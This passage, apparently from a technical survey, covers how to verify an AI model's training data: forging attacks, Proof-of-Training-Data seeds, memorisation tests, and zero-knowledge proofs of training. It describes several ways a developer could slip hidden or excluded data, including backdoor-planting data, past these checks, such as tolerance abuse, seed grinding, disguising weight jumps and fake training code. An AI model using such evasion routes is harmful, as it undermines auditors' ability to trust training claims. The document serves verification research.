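There are still roughly 2^43,000 possible batches of 2,048 sequences in the corpus. But the gradient of a 70-billion-weight model contains more than a trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. If gradients behaved like random numbers, it would be extremely unlikely for two different batches to produce exactly the same gradient, unless they differed only in duplicate sequences. Baluta considered this kind of argument but could not turn it into a proof, because the gradients didn't closely follow any known distribution.

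A full proof of training with exact arithmetic avoids the question of matching altogether, though it needs a great deal of computation for large models. It shows that

θ_T = F(θ_0, s_0, corpus, order, settings)

where F is the training program. If the initial values, order and settings are fixed in advance without reference to the excluded documents, those documents had no way to influence the weights except through what the filter left in the corpus. It no longer matters whether some other dataset could have produced the same weights, because the proof shows that the retained data did produce them.

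A loose tolerance weakens this conclusion considerably. The verifier starts each replay from the recorded weights, so a step-by-step check never adds up the deviations. If it accepts deviations of up to 1% of the length of an update, and they all point the same way, they can add up to 8,940 average updates over 894,000 steps, whereas the biology papers would fill only nine batches. Even a tolerance of one part in 100,000 leaves room for about nine average updates. These totals are upper limits, since later training might undo part of the effect, but a tolerance that looks negligible for one step can still be too large for the whole run. Rounding errors from honest training should mostly point in different directions, so a verifier could also check whether the deviations follow a pattern.

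Letting the developer choose the order of the training data is a problem even with exact arithmetic. Research from 2021, which Thudi and colleagues built on, found that order alone can steer what a model learns. A developer could use the excluded documents to decide which retained sequences to train on and when. Every update would be correct and every sequence committed, but the weights would still depend indirectly on the excluded documents. The developer can rule this out by committing in advance to a seed that determines the order.

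*zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has unlearned certain data, uses such verifiable randomness to guard against forgery. This can't prevent forgeries that replace an example with another that has nearly the same gradient, so the system flags suspicious examples separately. If a document in a retained corpus could replace an excluded paper in this way, the filter has probably missed a close copy, and the model could have learned the same material from it without any deception.

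### Evidence at the scale of language models

The forging experiments described here provide little evidence about large language models. The largest text model that Suliman and colleagues tested had 657,758 weights and classified film reviews as positive or not. A 70-billion-weight model is about 100,000 times larger.

Some features of large training runs favour the forger. Developers often train in bfloat16, use large batches and spread the work over thousands of chips, which can further vary the order of additions. In the small models, forging errors came closest to the noise when the researchers used bfloat16 and replaced only one example in a batch. But a forged batch for a large model has to match billions of weights at once, and nobody can safely predict from the small models which effect is stronger.

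The parity test of Baluta and colleagues would be hard to run at this scale. To rule out every replacement batch from the example corpus, the verifier would have to compute the gradient of each of the corpus's 1.83 billion sequences at the step being tested. That takes about as much computation as the entire one-pass training run, and the verifier would have to repeat it for every step it tested.

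*PoTS* (2025) checks language-model training more directly, by comparing individual training steps with the batch and settings that the developer declared. It looks for signs of poisoned data in the language-modelling head, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next token. This kind of check could catch a developer who trains on something quite different from the declared batch, but it would have to be far more sensitive to catch one who replaced a single excluded sequence among 2,048 with a retained sequence that has a similar gradient.

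## A batch order fixed by the data: Proof-of-Training-Data

A developer who controls the order of the training data can look for an order that steers the model, or for other batches that explain its existing weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed removing most of this freedom by computing the order from the data. It also tested whether saved weights match the declared order. A match gives some statistical evidence that the model trained on the listed batches.

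They were the first to address the problem directly, and they named it Proof-of-Training-Data. Earlier that year, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had outlined a broader scheme for checking training records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) had also suggested replaying a developer's checkpoints to verify that the developer used no other dataset.

### Uniqueness and faithfulness

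The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the ordered training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints of the weights saved at regular intervals. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. A valid protocol must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that lists a dataset other than the one used, even if the developer uses as much computation as is feasible to fake it. Proof-of-Learning, an older idea for settling who owns a model, only has to reject fakes that take less computation than training. That requirement is too weak here because a developer with something to hide might be willing to use more.

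Choi and colleagues split the task into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** The developer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints.
- **Faithfulness.** If the checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data, the verifier can detect this.

Forging maps violate uniqueness, and invented checkpoints violate faithfulness. The formal definition counts any difference between the datasets as a fake, but the proposed tests don't catch every difference. Choi and colleagues call the tests heuristics and accept that a verifier who does far less work than the developer will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents.

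### A seed that depends on every document

To meet the uniqueness condition, the developer hashes each document, joins the hashes, adds a number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand)

One public generator turns the seed s into the initial weights, and another turns it into an order for the documents. The last documents in that order serve as a held-out validation set. For a retained corpus, each d would be a packed sequence. Choi and colleagues mention that a Merkle tree could replace the long list of hashes, so the developer could reuse its published root and compute s = H(root ‖ s_rand).

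Suppose a corpus has five sequences, A to E, and the seed gives the order C, A, E, B, D. After training, the developer wants to hide B by replacing it with a harmless text that has nearly the same gradient at step 4. The new text has a new hash, which changes the seed. The order might now be E, D, B, A, C, with different initial weights. The new B comes third, when the model's weights are very different from those it was written for. If the developer adjusts the text again, the order changes again.

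The seed also prevents the developer from choosing initial weights close to the final ones and then inventing a short, innocent-looking training run between them. The developer could still try many seeds to find one that leads to the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would almost certainly fail for most neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10^158, equivalent arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to reach any of them, so it is very unlikely to end near the one the developer has. The argument fails for linear models, where every start leads to about the same solution, and they left open exactly which conditions it needs.

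### What 4.3 billion seeds allow

The developer's own number, s_rand, lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. It has 32 bits, so the developer can choose from 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, orders. That is a tiny fraction of the about 2^54,000,000,000 ways to arrange the 1.83 billion sequences in the 15-trillion-token example.

The developer can still search that fraction. The number comes last in the formula, so the developer needs to process the long list only once. At five million hashes per second, one processor core can compute all the seeds in about 14 minutes. If the generator can compute the position of a single sequence without shuffling the whole list, checking a few positions for each seed is also quick.

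About 4,800 of the seeds would put two chosen sequences into the same batch, but there is only about a 0.5% chance that at least one seed would put three there. The developer could also expect about 43 seeds to place four chosen sequences in the last 1% of training. Choosing the seed therefore gives the developer far too little control to arrange thousands of batches. The developer would also usually have to train on an order to find out how it affects the finished model.

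However, the developer can easily get around the 32-bit limit. Adding or removing one harmless document gives the developer another 4.3 billion seeds, and so does reordering the documents before hashing. Sorting the hashes prevents only the reordering.

A better solution is to add randomness that nobody knows until the developer has committed to the corpus. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) does this in a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes sorted commitments to its training examples, then takes the batch order from a public source of random bits. A developer who dislikes the order would have to publish a new commitment, and outsiders could ask why. The paper also describes a version that uses the Merkle root instead of public randomness, but this again lets the developer edit the data and try another root.

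### Testing what the model has just learned

A developer could publish the correct order and still train on something else. To check the checkpoints, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily overfits to text it has just seen. They measure this with the loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. For a document d and weights W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on validation documents − loss on d

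The change in this score over segment i is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_i−1)

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 during a segment, while the loss on one of the segment's documents falls from 3.40 to 3.30. The document's score rises from −0.20 to −0.12, so ΔM is 0.08. Subtracting the validation loss removes the model's 0.02 improvement on text in general.

A single document is too noisy to prove much, so the verifier takes a sample. It finds the median ΔM for documents from the whole run, then counts how many documents from the declared segment have a higher ΔM. If the declared order were wrong, each document would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and the chance of 65 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 0.2%. The test shows only that documents belong to a segment, not the order in which the model saw them within it.

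A similar test estimates how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the score that 10% of validation documents fall below. Skipped documents should also fall below it about 10% of the time, and documents used in training should do so less often. If 4% of the training documents sampled from a segment fall below it, at most about 40% of the segment can be missing, since a larger share would have produced more low scores.

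### GPT-2, Pythia and later models

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data.

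In the GPT-2 run, average memorisation of each segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it, then faded. The verifier could detect this pattern with 1% of the data and sometimes with 0.1%. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the scores for recent and validation documents largely overlapped.

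The tests caught several kinds of false record. In one experiment, the transcript switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint, as a developer might do to hide forbidden data in the early part of the second run. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of data from the segments before it. A developer could hide the jump by averaging the two sets of weights to create intermediate checkpoints, but these checkpoints had not memorised the data the transcript listed for them. The test for skipped data distinguished an honest GPT-2 segment from ones that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data, though it worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model.

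These tests add about 1.3% to the training computation. For each segment, the verifier needs the losses on four samples, each as large as 1% of the segment. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the total is 4 · 1% · 1/3, or about 1.3%. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the tests take roughly 58,000 chip-hours. Retraining suspicious segments adds about 4,900 chip-hours for every 1,000 steps.

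Later research confirms that training order has a detectable effect on larger models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between how well a model predicted its training examples and the order in which they appeared in training. It tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one measured arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

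The test was designed to let a developer prove that somebody else's product is based on its model, but an outsider with the committed order could also apply it to a released file. It needs no intermediate checkpoints, and its false-alarm rate is exact if the developer shuffled the data randomly. Even after some fine-tuning, a match would show that the file came from a run with that order, but it would not rule out other training data.

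Training order leaves a trace in a model's internal activations as well as in its loss. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six similar datasets in turn. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished names the model had learned about early from those it had learned about late, with about 90% accuracy. Differences in loss did not seem to explain the result.

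### Data that the developer does not declare

The most important experiment for a claim about excluded documents is one where the developer trains on all the declared data and secretly adds more. Choi and colleagues picked the 1st, 10th or 18th segment of the GPT-2 run and enlarged it by either 50% with web text or 5% with code from GitHub. A segment has about 490 million tokens, so the code came to roughly 25 million.

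The memorisation test found nothing unusual, because the model had still learned the declared documents and the verifier had no undeclared ones to test. But the weights moved noticeably further in the altered segment than in its neighbours, which would make a verifier suspicious. Retraining the segment on the declared data gave weights that were clearly further from the recorded ones than repeated honest runs were from each other. Retraining also exposed an addition of one thirty-second, or about 3%, in the smallest Pythia model.

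These additions are still large compared with the biology papers from *Deep Ignorance*. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the example run has 894 segments, and nine batches of papers would lengthen one segment by only 0.9%. If that didn't produce a visible jump in the weights, a verifier who retrained nine random segments would have about a 1% chance of picking the one with the papers. If the developer spread the papers evenly, each segment would contain about 20 extra sequences among two million. Retraining any segment could then reveal the cheat, but only if hardware noise were small enough. Rounding logs such as those in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* could help.

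A developer can also disguise the jump by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, or by dropping as much declared data as it adds. The test for skipped data might catch the dropped data, but it isn't precise enough to detect nine skipped batches. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, the test's upper limit on missing data was about 5% even for an honest segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not catch small additions, including copyrighted works and data that plant a backdoor.

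Recent tests of this approach support that warning. The *OVIG* experiments used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. An attacker who secretly altered the updates changed the targeted predictions in 86% of cases, whether or not a simplified memorisation check was used. Comparing gradients during a replay stopped every attempt. *Training Witnesses* also found that a memorisation test could not reliably detect added data.

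### Testing the excluded documents themselves

A filtered corpus gives the verifier an advantage that Choi and colleagues did not assume. The developer knows which documents the filter removed. If the developer has kept those documents, the verifier could measure the model's loss on a sample of them at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives a good indication of how well this might work. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with new documents inserted into the data. They matched the documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose which one of each pair to insert by coin toss. They then compared the resulting model with the original, which was trained with the same seed.

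In 85% of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure improved the model's predictions of the inserted document more than its predictions of the partner. This effect was too small to identify individual documents, since the main test detected only 3.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even with the original model for comparison. For a collection, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection. The effect also faded to at most 21% of its peak by the end of the stage for documents that the model saw early, so an inspector should test the intermediate checkpoints as well as the released model.

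An inspector checking a biology filter could also find that retained biology articles make excluded papers look as if the model had trained on them. In the experiment, training on some scientific papers made it easier for the model to predict others it never saw. This indirect effect was almost twice as large as the direct effect of training on a given paper once, and testing more documents does not average it away. To account for it, the inspector would need similar papers that the model certainly never saw, such as ones published after training ended.

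Even a well-designed test could miss a hazardous paper that was never in the original corpus.

### What a fixed order adds to a membership proof

A membership proof alone lets the developer fill the batches with any committed sequences. If the order is derived from the corpus root and later public randomness, a given training program has only one valid batch order. An outsider with the public list of salted hashes can compute that order without a separate proof for each batch. A developer who wants to hide the order would have to prove in zero knowledge that the batches follow it.

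The fixed order also prevents the developer from using excluded documents to decide when the model sees each retained one. Because the initial weights are fixed too, an honest transcript cannot start from a model already trained on excluded documents. But the developer could list the correct initial weights and then switch to such a model before the first checkpoint, so the verifier should always retrain the first segment.

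The seed offers no protection if the corpus itself contains excluded documents, or if the developer inserts extra updates between the declared batches. The verifier must also inspect the training code, because a replay can match perfectly even if the program only appears to train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one such program, which overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data.

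Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the protocol requires the verifier to see the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running it on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes combining segment replays and memorisation tests with weight snapshots that the chips record and ideally sign. The verifier could then compare the developer's checkpoints with a record made during the run.

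### When the data arrive during training

The seed requires the developer to have the whole dataset before training begins. This suits a single pass over a finished corpus, but developers often change the mixture of data partway through. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, does not require the procedure to be fixed in advance, because researchers often search for a good configuration as they go.

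Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrive in large blocks. The developer hashes each new block, computes a new seed, and continues training in the resulting order. Each block must have too many possible orders for the developer to try them all. A block of eight examples has only 40,320 orders, which a computer can list instantly, but a block of a hundred has far too many. As with later training stages, the verifier must also check that training on each block starts from the previous block's final weights.

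The method does not work for online learning, where examples arrive continuously, or for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its attempts during training. The developer could save each group of attempts and compute an order for the group afterwards, but by then the developer would know the weights and could discard or rewrite attempts until it got the result it wanted.

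## Proving the gradients as well: zero-knowledge proofs of training

Statistical tests on saved weights can miss small additions to the data, so an outsider who wants stronger evidence needs proof of the updates themselves. A proof of training links every batch to the weights it produced. For each step t, the developer proves two things about the same committed batch b_t:

- every row of b_t belongs to the committed corpus;
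- (θ_t, s_t) = Update(θ_t−1, s_t−1, b_t).

Each step must start from the weight commitment that the previous step ended with. If a developer makes an unrecorded update, the weights no longer match that commitment and the next step's proof fails. If the starting weights are public and a hash matches the final weights θ_T to the released file, the proofs form an unbroken chain from the corpus to that file.

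Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined the zero-knowledge version, zkPoT, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). They treat training as a function:

model = Train(data, rand)

Here, rand stands for the random numbers that training uses, for example to shuffle the data. The developer commits to both inputs, then publishes a commitment to the model and a proof. The proof is sound if nobody can feasibly get the verifier to accept any other model. The definition does not allow near matches, which the published forging attacks depend on.

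### One proved step

The one-weight model from the discussion of forging shows what the developer proves at each step. Its weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the batch contains the examples (2, 5) and (1, 3). Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies every value by a scale factor, here 1,000, and divides the product by 1,000 whenever two scaled values are multiplied.

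1. The developer opens the batch inside the proof, which gives (2,000, 5,000) and (1,000, 3,000).
2. In the forward pass, the model predicts 2,000 and 1,000, so the errors are −3,000 and −2,000.
3. In the backward pass, the gradients are −6,000 and −2,000, with an average of −4,000.
4. The optimiser multiplies the average by the learning rate, 100, and divides by 1,000, which gives −400. Subtracting this from the old weight gives 1,400.
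5. The developer commits to the new weight, which stands for 1.4.

The membership check applies to the first of these operations. All the arithmetic is correct, but the batch contains (2, 5), the excluded example. A lookup argument over the same batch commitment fails because (2, 5) is not in the corpus table.

In a language model, the tokens of a packed sequence serve as both inputs and labels, because the model learns to predict each next token. One commitment to the sequence therefore fixes both, which prevents the kind of gap Sharma found between errors and labels. The verifier must also fix how much each token counts toward the loss. In ordinary pretraining every predicted token counts equally, so this rule can be public.

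The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to get Y = X·W. Given the gradient G for Y, the backward pass computes two more products of the same size, Xᵀ·G, which is the gradient for the weights, and G·Wᵀ, which is the gradient passed to the layer below. The optimiser then updates each weight separately. Adam, the usual choice, takes square roots, which a proof can check by squaring the result instead of recomputing the root.

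### Checking a matrix product at one point

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, checks a whole matrix product from a few random combinations. Repeating every multiplication inside the proof would take far too much work.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). After the developer commits to all three, the verifier picks random numbers, say u = 2 for rows and v = 3 for columns. Mixing the rows of A with the weights 1 − u and u gives −1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6). Mixing the columns of B with the weights 1 − v and v gives −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding up gives 40 + 60 = 100. Mixing C both ways must give the same number:

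2·19 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·50 = 100

If the developer had entered 51 instead of 50, the result would be 106.

The verifier doesn't have the matrices, so it can't compute the mixtures itself. The developer sends the polynomial g(w) = 40 + 18w + 2w², whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms, 40 and 60. The verifier checks that they add up to 100, picks another random number, say w = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The result must equal the product of one value from A's commitment and one from B's, here 9 · 16. Each round halves the number of terms, so rows of 16,384 entries need 14 rounds.

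The checks run backward through the network's layers. A claim about a layer's output becomes a claim about its weights and its input, which is the output of the layer before it. In Solberg's system for inference, the checks start at the choice of the next token and end at the embedding, where the model converts tokens into lists of numbers. To save memory, the prover keeps only the values that pass between layers and recomputes the rest. A training proof built this way would connect to the corpus lookup at the embedding.

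### From logistic regression to image models

Garg and colleagues built their first system for logistic regression. The prover simulates a calculation shared among virtual parties, each holding a fragment of the data, and commits to each party's record of the calculation. The verifier then picks some of the parties to inspect. Short proofs cover the parties' additions and multiplications, so the prover doesn't have to send their full records.

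The system also covers the choice of batches. The developer divides the committed data into batches, and a permutation check confirms that later passes use the same data in the declared order. The verifier can supply the random numbers, which stops the developer from choosing a convenient order.

For 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the main proof took 518 seconds, and the data checks, which the developer can reuse for another model, took another 3,690. Ordinary training took about one second, so the main proof and data checks together took around 4,200 times as long. Training with the large whole numbers that the proof system uses took 11.5 seconds, so the switch to those numbers accounted for only a small part of the slowdown.

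Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) moved on to neural networks with several layers in *zkDL*. Their main difficulty was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. During backpropagation, ReLU lets a gradient through only where the input was positive. Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but not a choice that depends on a number's sign.

The developer therefore commits to each input's absolute value and a bit for its sign. For an input of −3, the absolute value is 3 and the bit is 0, so the output is 3 · 0 = 0, and the gradient is also multiplied by 0. For an input of 3, the bit is 1, so the input and the gradient both pass through unchanged. The proof must also show that each bit is 0 or 1 and matches the input's sign.

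With these values committed at every layer and step, the proof no longer has to follow the order of training. Sun and colleagues stack the same operation from many layers and steps and check them together. Stacking N matrix products adds only about log N rounds to the check. For an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and 64 images per batch, they report that proving takes less than one second per step on GPUs. The developer commits to the training data, and both sides agree on the training procedure, including the number of steps and the learning rate. Proving that the batches were chosen by a particular rule would need a separate check.

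*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, which keeps the final proof short however long training lasts. Each proof covers the current update and confirms that the previous proof was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and the developer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance. Without this recursion, the total size of the proofs would grow with every step (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023).

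Abbaszadeh and colleagues report in their preprint that Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image model with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per batch. The proof is 1.36 megabytes, and the verifier checks it in 103 milliseconds. In the later published version, proving takes about 15 minutes per step. Kaizen guarantees correct training on a committed dataset, but this alone does not determine which examples belong in each batch.

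ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, goes furthest in fixing which examples go into each batch. It takes the order of the examples from public random bits, so the verifier knows which example commitments each step must open. One or more proofs cover each batch's forward pass, backward pass and weight update. Training has to start from random weights or a public model.

| System | Commitment to the data | Proof of batch selection | Largest model | Proving time |
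|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One commitment to the data and random numbers | Yes, by permutation check | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 70 minutes for the run |
| zkDL | Commitments to arrays of training data | Not part of the stated guarantee | Eight layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step of 64 images |
| Kaizen | Committed dataset | Not part of the stated guarantee | VGG-11, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step of 16 images |
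| ZkAudit | One published hash per example | Yes, from public randomness | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image |

The times are not directly comparable. VGG-11 applies each convolutional weight at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per weight than a simple network, and Kaizen also has to prove that the earlier proofs are valid. Even so, for a run of 894,000 steps, proving would take about ten days at zkDL's rate and about 25 years at Kaizen's, for models several thousand times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter language model.

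### Fine-tuning steps for language models

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended update proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The system, later renamed VeriLoRA, covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training small adapters beside frozen weights. For example, a frozen 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, while a pair of adapters of 5,000 by 8 and 8 by 5,000 has only 80,000.

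The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the changes to the adapters. Sumcheck handles the matrix products. Liao and colleagues use lookup arguments to check both the values and the gradients of functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the proof takes about 250 seconds per step for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model on an A100 chip.

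VeriLoRA proves real training steps, but the developer updates only a small fraction of the weights. In pretraining, the developer would have to compute and prove gradients for every weight matrix, then commit to billions of changed values after each step. VeriLoRA would be more useful for fine-tuning after a verified pretraining run. It proves only the calculation within a step, so the developer would still need to add a corpus lookup and a rule for choosing batches.

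### A proof of training that contains no training

*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, handles models of similar size but proves something different, despite the last three letters of its name. The developer first commits to the finished weights θ. The auditor then chooses text S, and the developer proves that the model achieves a score v on it:

v = L(f_θ(S))

Here, f_θ is the model's forward pass and L is the scoring rule. The statement leaves out the training data, the backward pass and the optimiser. The paper acknowledges this and contrasts its approach with the definition of Garg and colleagues.

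*zkLLMPoT* reports 41 to 59 seconds of proving for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, each on 512 tokens. The researchers measured individual operations on synthetic numbers and added up the times according to each model's design, without timing a complete proof. For the smaller models, softmax took more than half the total, and committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds, though the developer has to do that only once.

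The paper compares these times with Kaizen's and ZkAudit's in a table and concludes that its system certifies a much larger model in less time than others need for a single step. But the systems prove different things. A thousand more training steps, on any data, would not change the time a *zkLLMPoT* proof takes, because the proof would include none of them.

An auditor could still test a filtered model this way by submitting unpublished questions on hazardous biology and having the developer prove that the committed model does no better than guessing. The developer commits to the model before seeing the questions, so it can't adjust the model to them. But a developer that trained on excluded papers and then suppressed the answers might also pass. Fine-tuning would probably undo that suppression much faster than it restored knowledge in the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance*. For open weights,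 the proof is largely unnecessary because anyone can download the model and run the test.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to avoid proving each step, which is to prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for its data. This suits logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights, which has one best solution. A language model has no known best solution for a verifier to compare against, so proving its training still means proving the steps.

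### What a full run would cost

Direct checking, in which the proof repeats each multiplication and addition, gives an upper reference point for the cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for one multiply-add, mostly to reproduce the rounding of floating-point numbers. Training needs about three multiply-adds per parameter for each token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a 405-billion-parameter model, that gives

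405 billion · 3 · 90 ≈ 110 trillion constraints

for a single token. This is about 40 times the 2.7 trillion constraints needed to prove membership for the whole 15-trillion-token corpus with separate Merkle paths. Even for a 70-billion-parameter model, one token takes seven times as many constraints as the whole membership proof.

Rounding accounts for much of this. In fixed-point arithmetic, one multiplication takes about one constraint, and the proof can round once at the end of a long sum. One token in the 405-billion-parameter model then takes about 1.2 trillion constraints, so three tokens still take more constraints than the membership total.

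Sumcheck lowers the cost much further because its prover does not repeat the multiplications inside the proof. *SafetyNets* (2017), an early system for checking neural networks in the cloud, gives the growth of the prover's work for one layer as

outputs · (inputs + batch)

A direct check needs outputs · inputs · batch multiply-adds. For a weight matrix of 16,384 by 16,384, a realistic size for a very large language model, and a batch of 16.8 million tokens, that is about 4.5 quadrillion. The *SafetyNets* formula gives about 275 billion operations, roughly 16,000 times fewer. The developer still has to multiply the matrices once, but it does that anyway to train the model.

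The real saving is smaller, since each operation in a proof takes much longer than one on a training chip. The developer must also commit to the layers' values and prove functions such as softmax, which sumcheck cannot handle alone. *zkLLMPoT* gives an idea of the remaining overhead. Proving a forward pass of 512 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. A chip working at 400 trillion operations per second, the rate assumed earlier, needs about 0.033 seconds to run the same pass, so the proof took about 4,000 times as long.

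If the same ratio held for training, the proof for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 17 billion chip-hours, or two years on a million chips. This is only a rough estimate. The ratio might be better for a larger model, since proving time grew more slowly than model size in those benchmarks, but it leaves out the commitments and any recursion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, about 500,000 times the compute used for training, which would take roughly 250 years on the same million chips.

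The commitments alone would take more compute than the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to a model on one A100. At that rate, committing to 70 billion weights takes about two and a half hours. Doing so after each of 894,000 steps takes about 2.3 million chip-hours, more than half as much as the training. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, and committing to those as well brings the total to about 7 million chip-hours, not including the proofs of the computation. Faster, hash-based commitments or proving only a sample of the steps could reduce this total.

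### Which arithmetic the proof covers

The systems that prove gradients also change the arithmetic used in training. Garg and colleagues use fixed-point numbers instead of the floating-point numbers that training chips use, and they replace the smooth curve in logistic regression with three straight lines.

Small choices about scaling and rounding can make the result inaccurate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example in which softmax should return 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the two exponentials are 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing directly and rounding gives 0 and 1. Scaling down the sum first gives 1/4 and 1/2. Multiplying the exponentials by another 1,000 before dividing gives 333 and 667, which is close enough at that scale. In their experiments, rounding to the nearest whole number instead of towards zero improved accuracy by up to 11%. A larger scale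 factor also improved accuracy, but each doubling nearly doubled the proving time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider fixed-point proofs unacceptable for training because they verify a different calculation from the one the chips performed. For a claim about excluded documents, whether this objection matters depends on which weights the developer releases. If the developer releases the weights from the proved fixed-point run, the proof shows how those weights were produced, and outsiders don't need to know what any other run did. The claim still requires that the starting weights and settings didn't depend on excluded documents.

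If the developer releases the weights from its floating-point run, the proof covers a similar model but not the public one. The two runs start with tiny rounding differences, which can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps until the final weights have little in common. The developer could prove each step separately, starting from the weights the chips recorded, and allow a small error, but this would bring back the tolerance that forgers can exploit.

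To bring the proofs closer to the hardware, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose encoding floating-point rounding, which is why their multiply-adds need so many constraints. They say nobody has demonstrated a proof of backpropagation for at least a million parameters. zkDL and Kaizen have both exceeded that size, so this is true only if they mean proofs of native floating-point training.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) instead adapts sumcheck to numbers with rounding errors. In one part of the protocol, the prover sends a polynomial as a list of values, and the verifier reconstructs its coefficients. If each value is off by at most e, each coefficient changes by at most e, however many values there are. This could make sumcheck usable with ordinary chip arithmetic, but the allowed errors would still have to be too small to hide a few batches over the whole run.

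### A correct run on the wrong corpus

A full proof takes the committed corpus as given, and Garg and colleagues assume in their definition that the trainer makes the commitment honestly. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the developer put excluded papers back into the corpus before committing to it.

Their discussion of fine-tuning suggests one remedy. When a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the owner of the larger model could sign those outputs, and the trainer would prove that every committed input has a valid signature. Similarly, an independent body could run the filter and sign the retained documents. Outsiders would then have to trust that body, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

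ZkAudit's follow-up proofs about the committed data offer an alternative that needs no outside signer. The developer could run the filter on the corpus and prove how many documents it rejects, which is zero for a properly filtered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' filters needed less than 1% of the computation used for training, so proving them should also take much less work than proving the updates. However, filters work on whole documents, so the developer would also have to prove that its packing software turned exactly those documents into the committed sequences.

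Either method would show that the agreed filter had approved every document in the corpus. Any hazardous documents the filter missed would also be approved, and the proof of training would still be valid with them included.

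## Checking a sample of training steps: a 2026 blueprint and Training Witnesses

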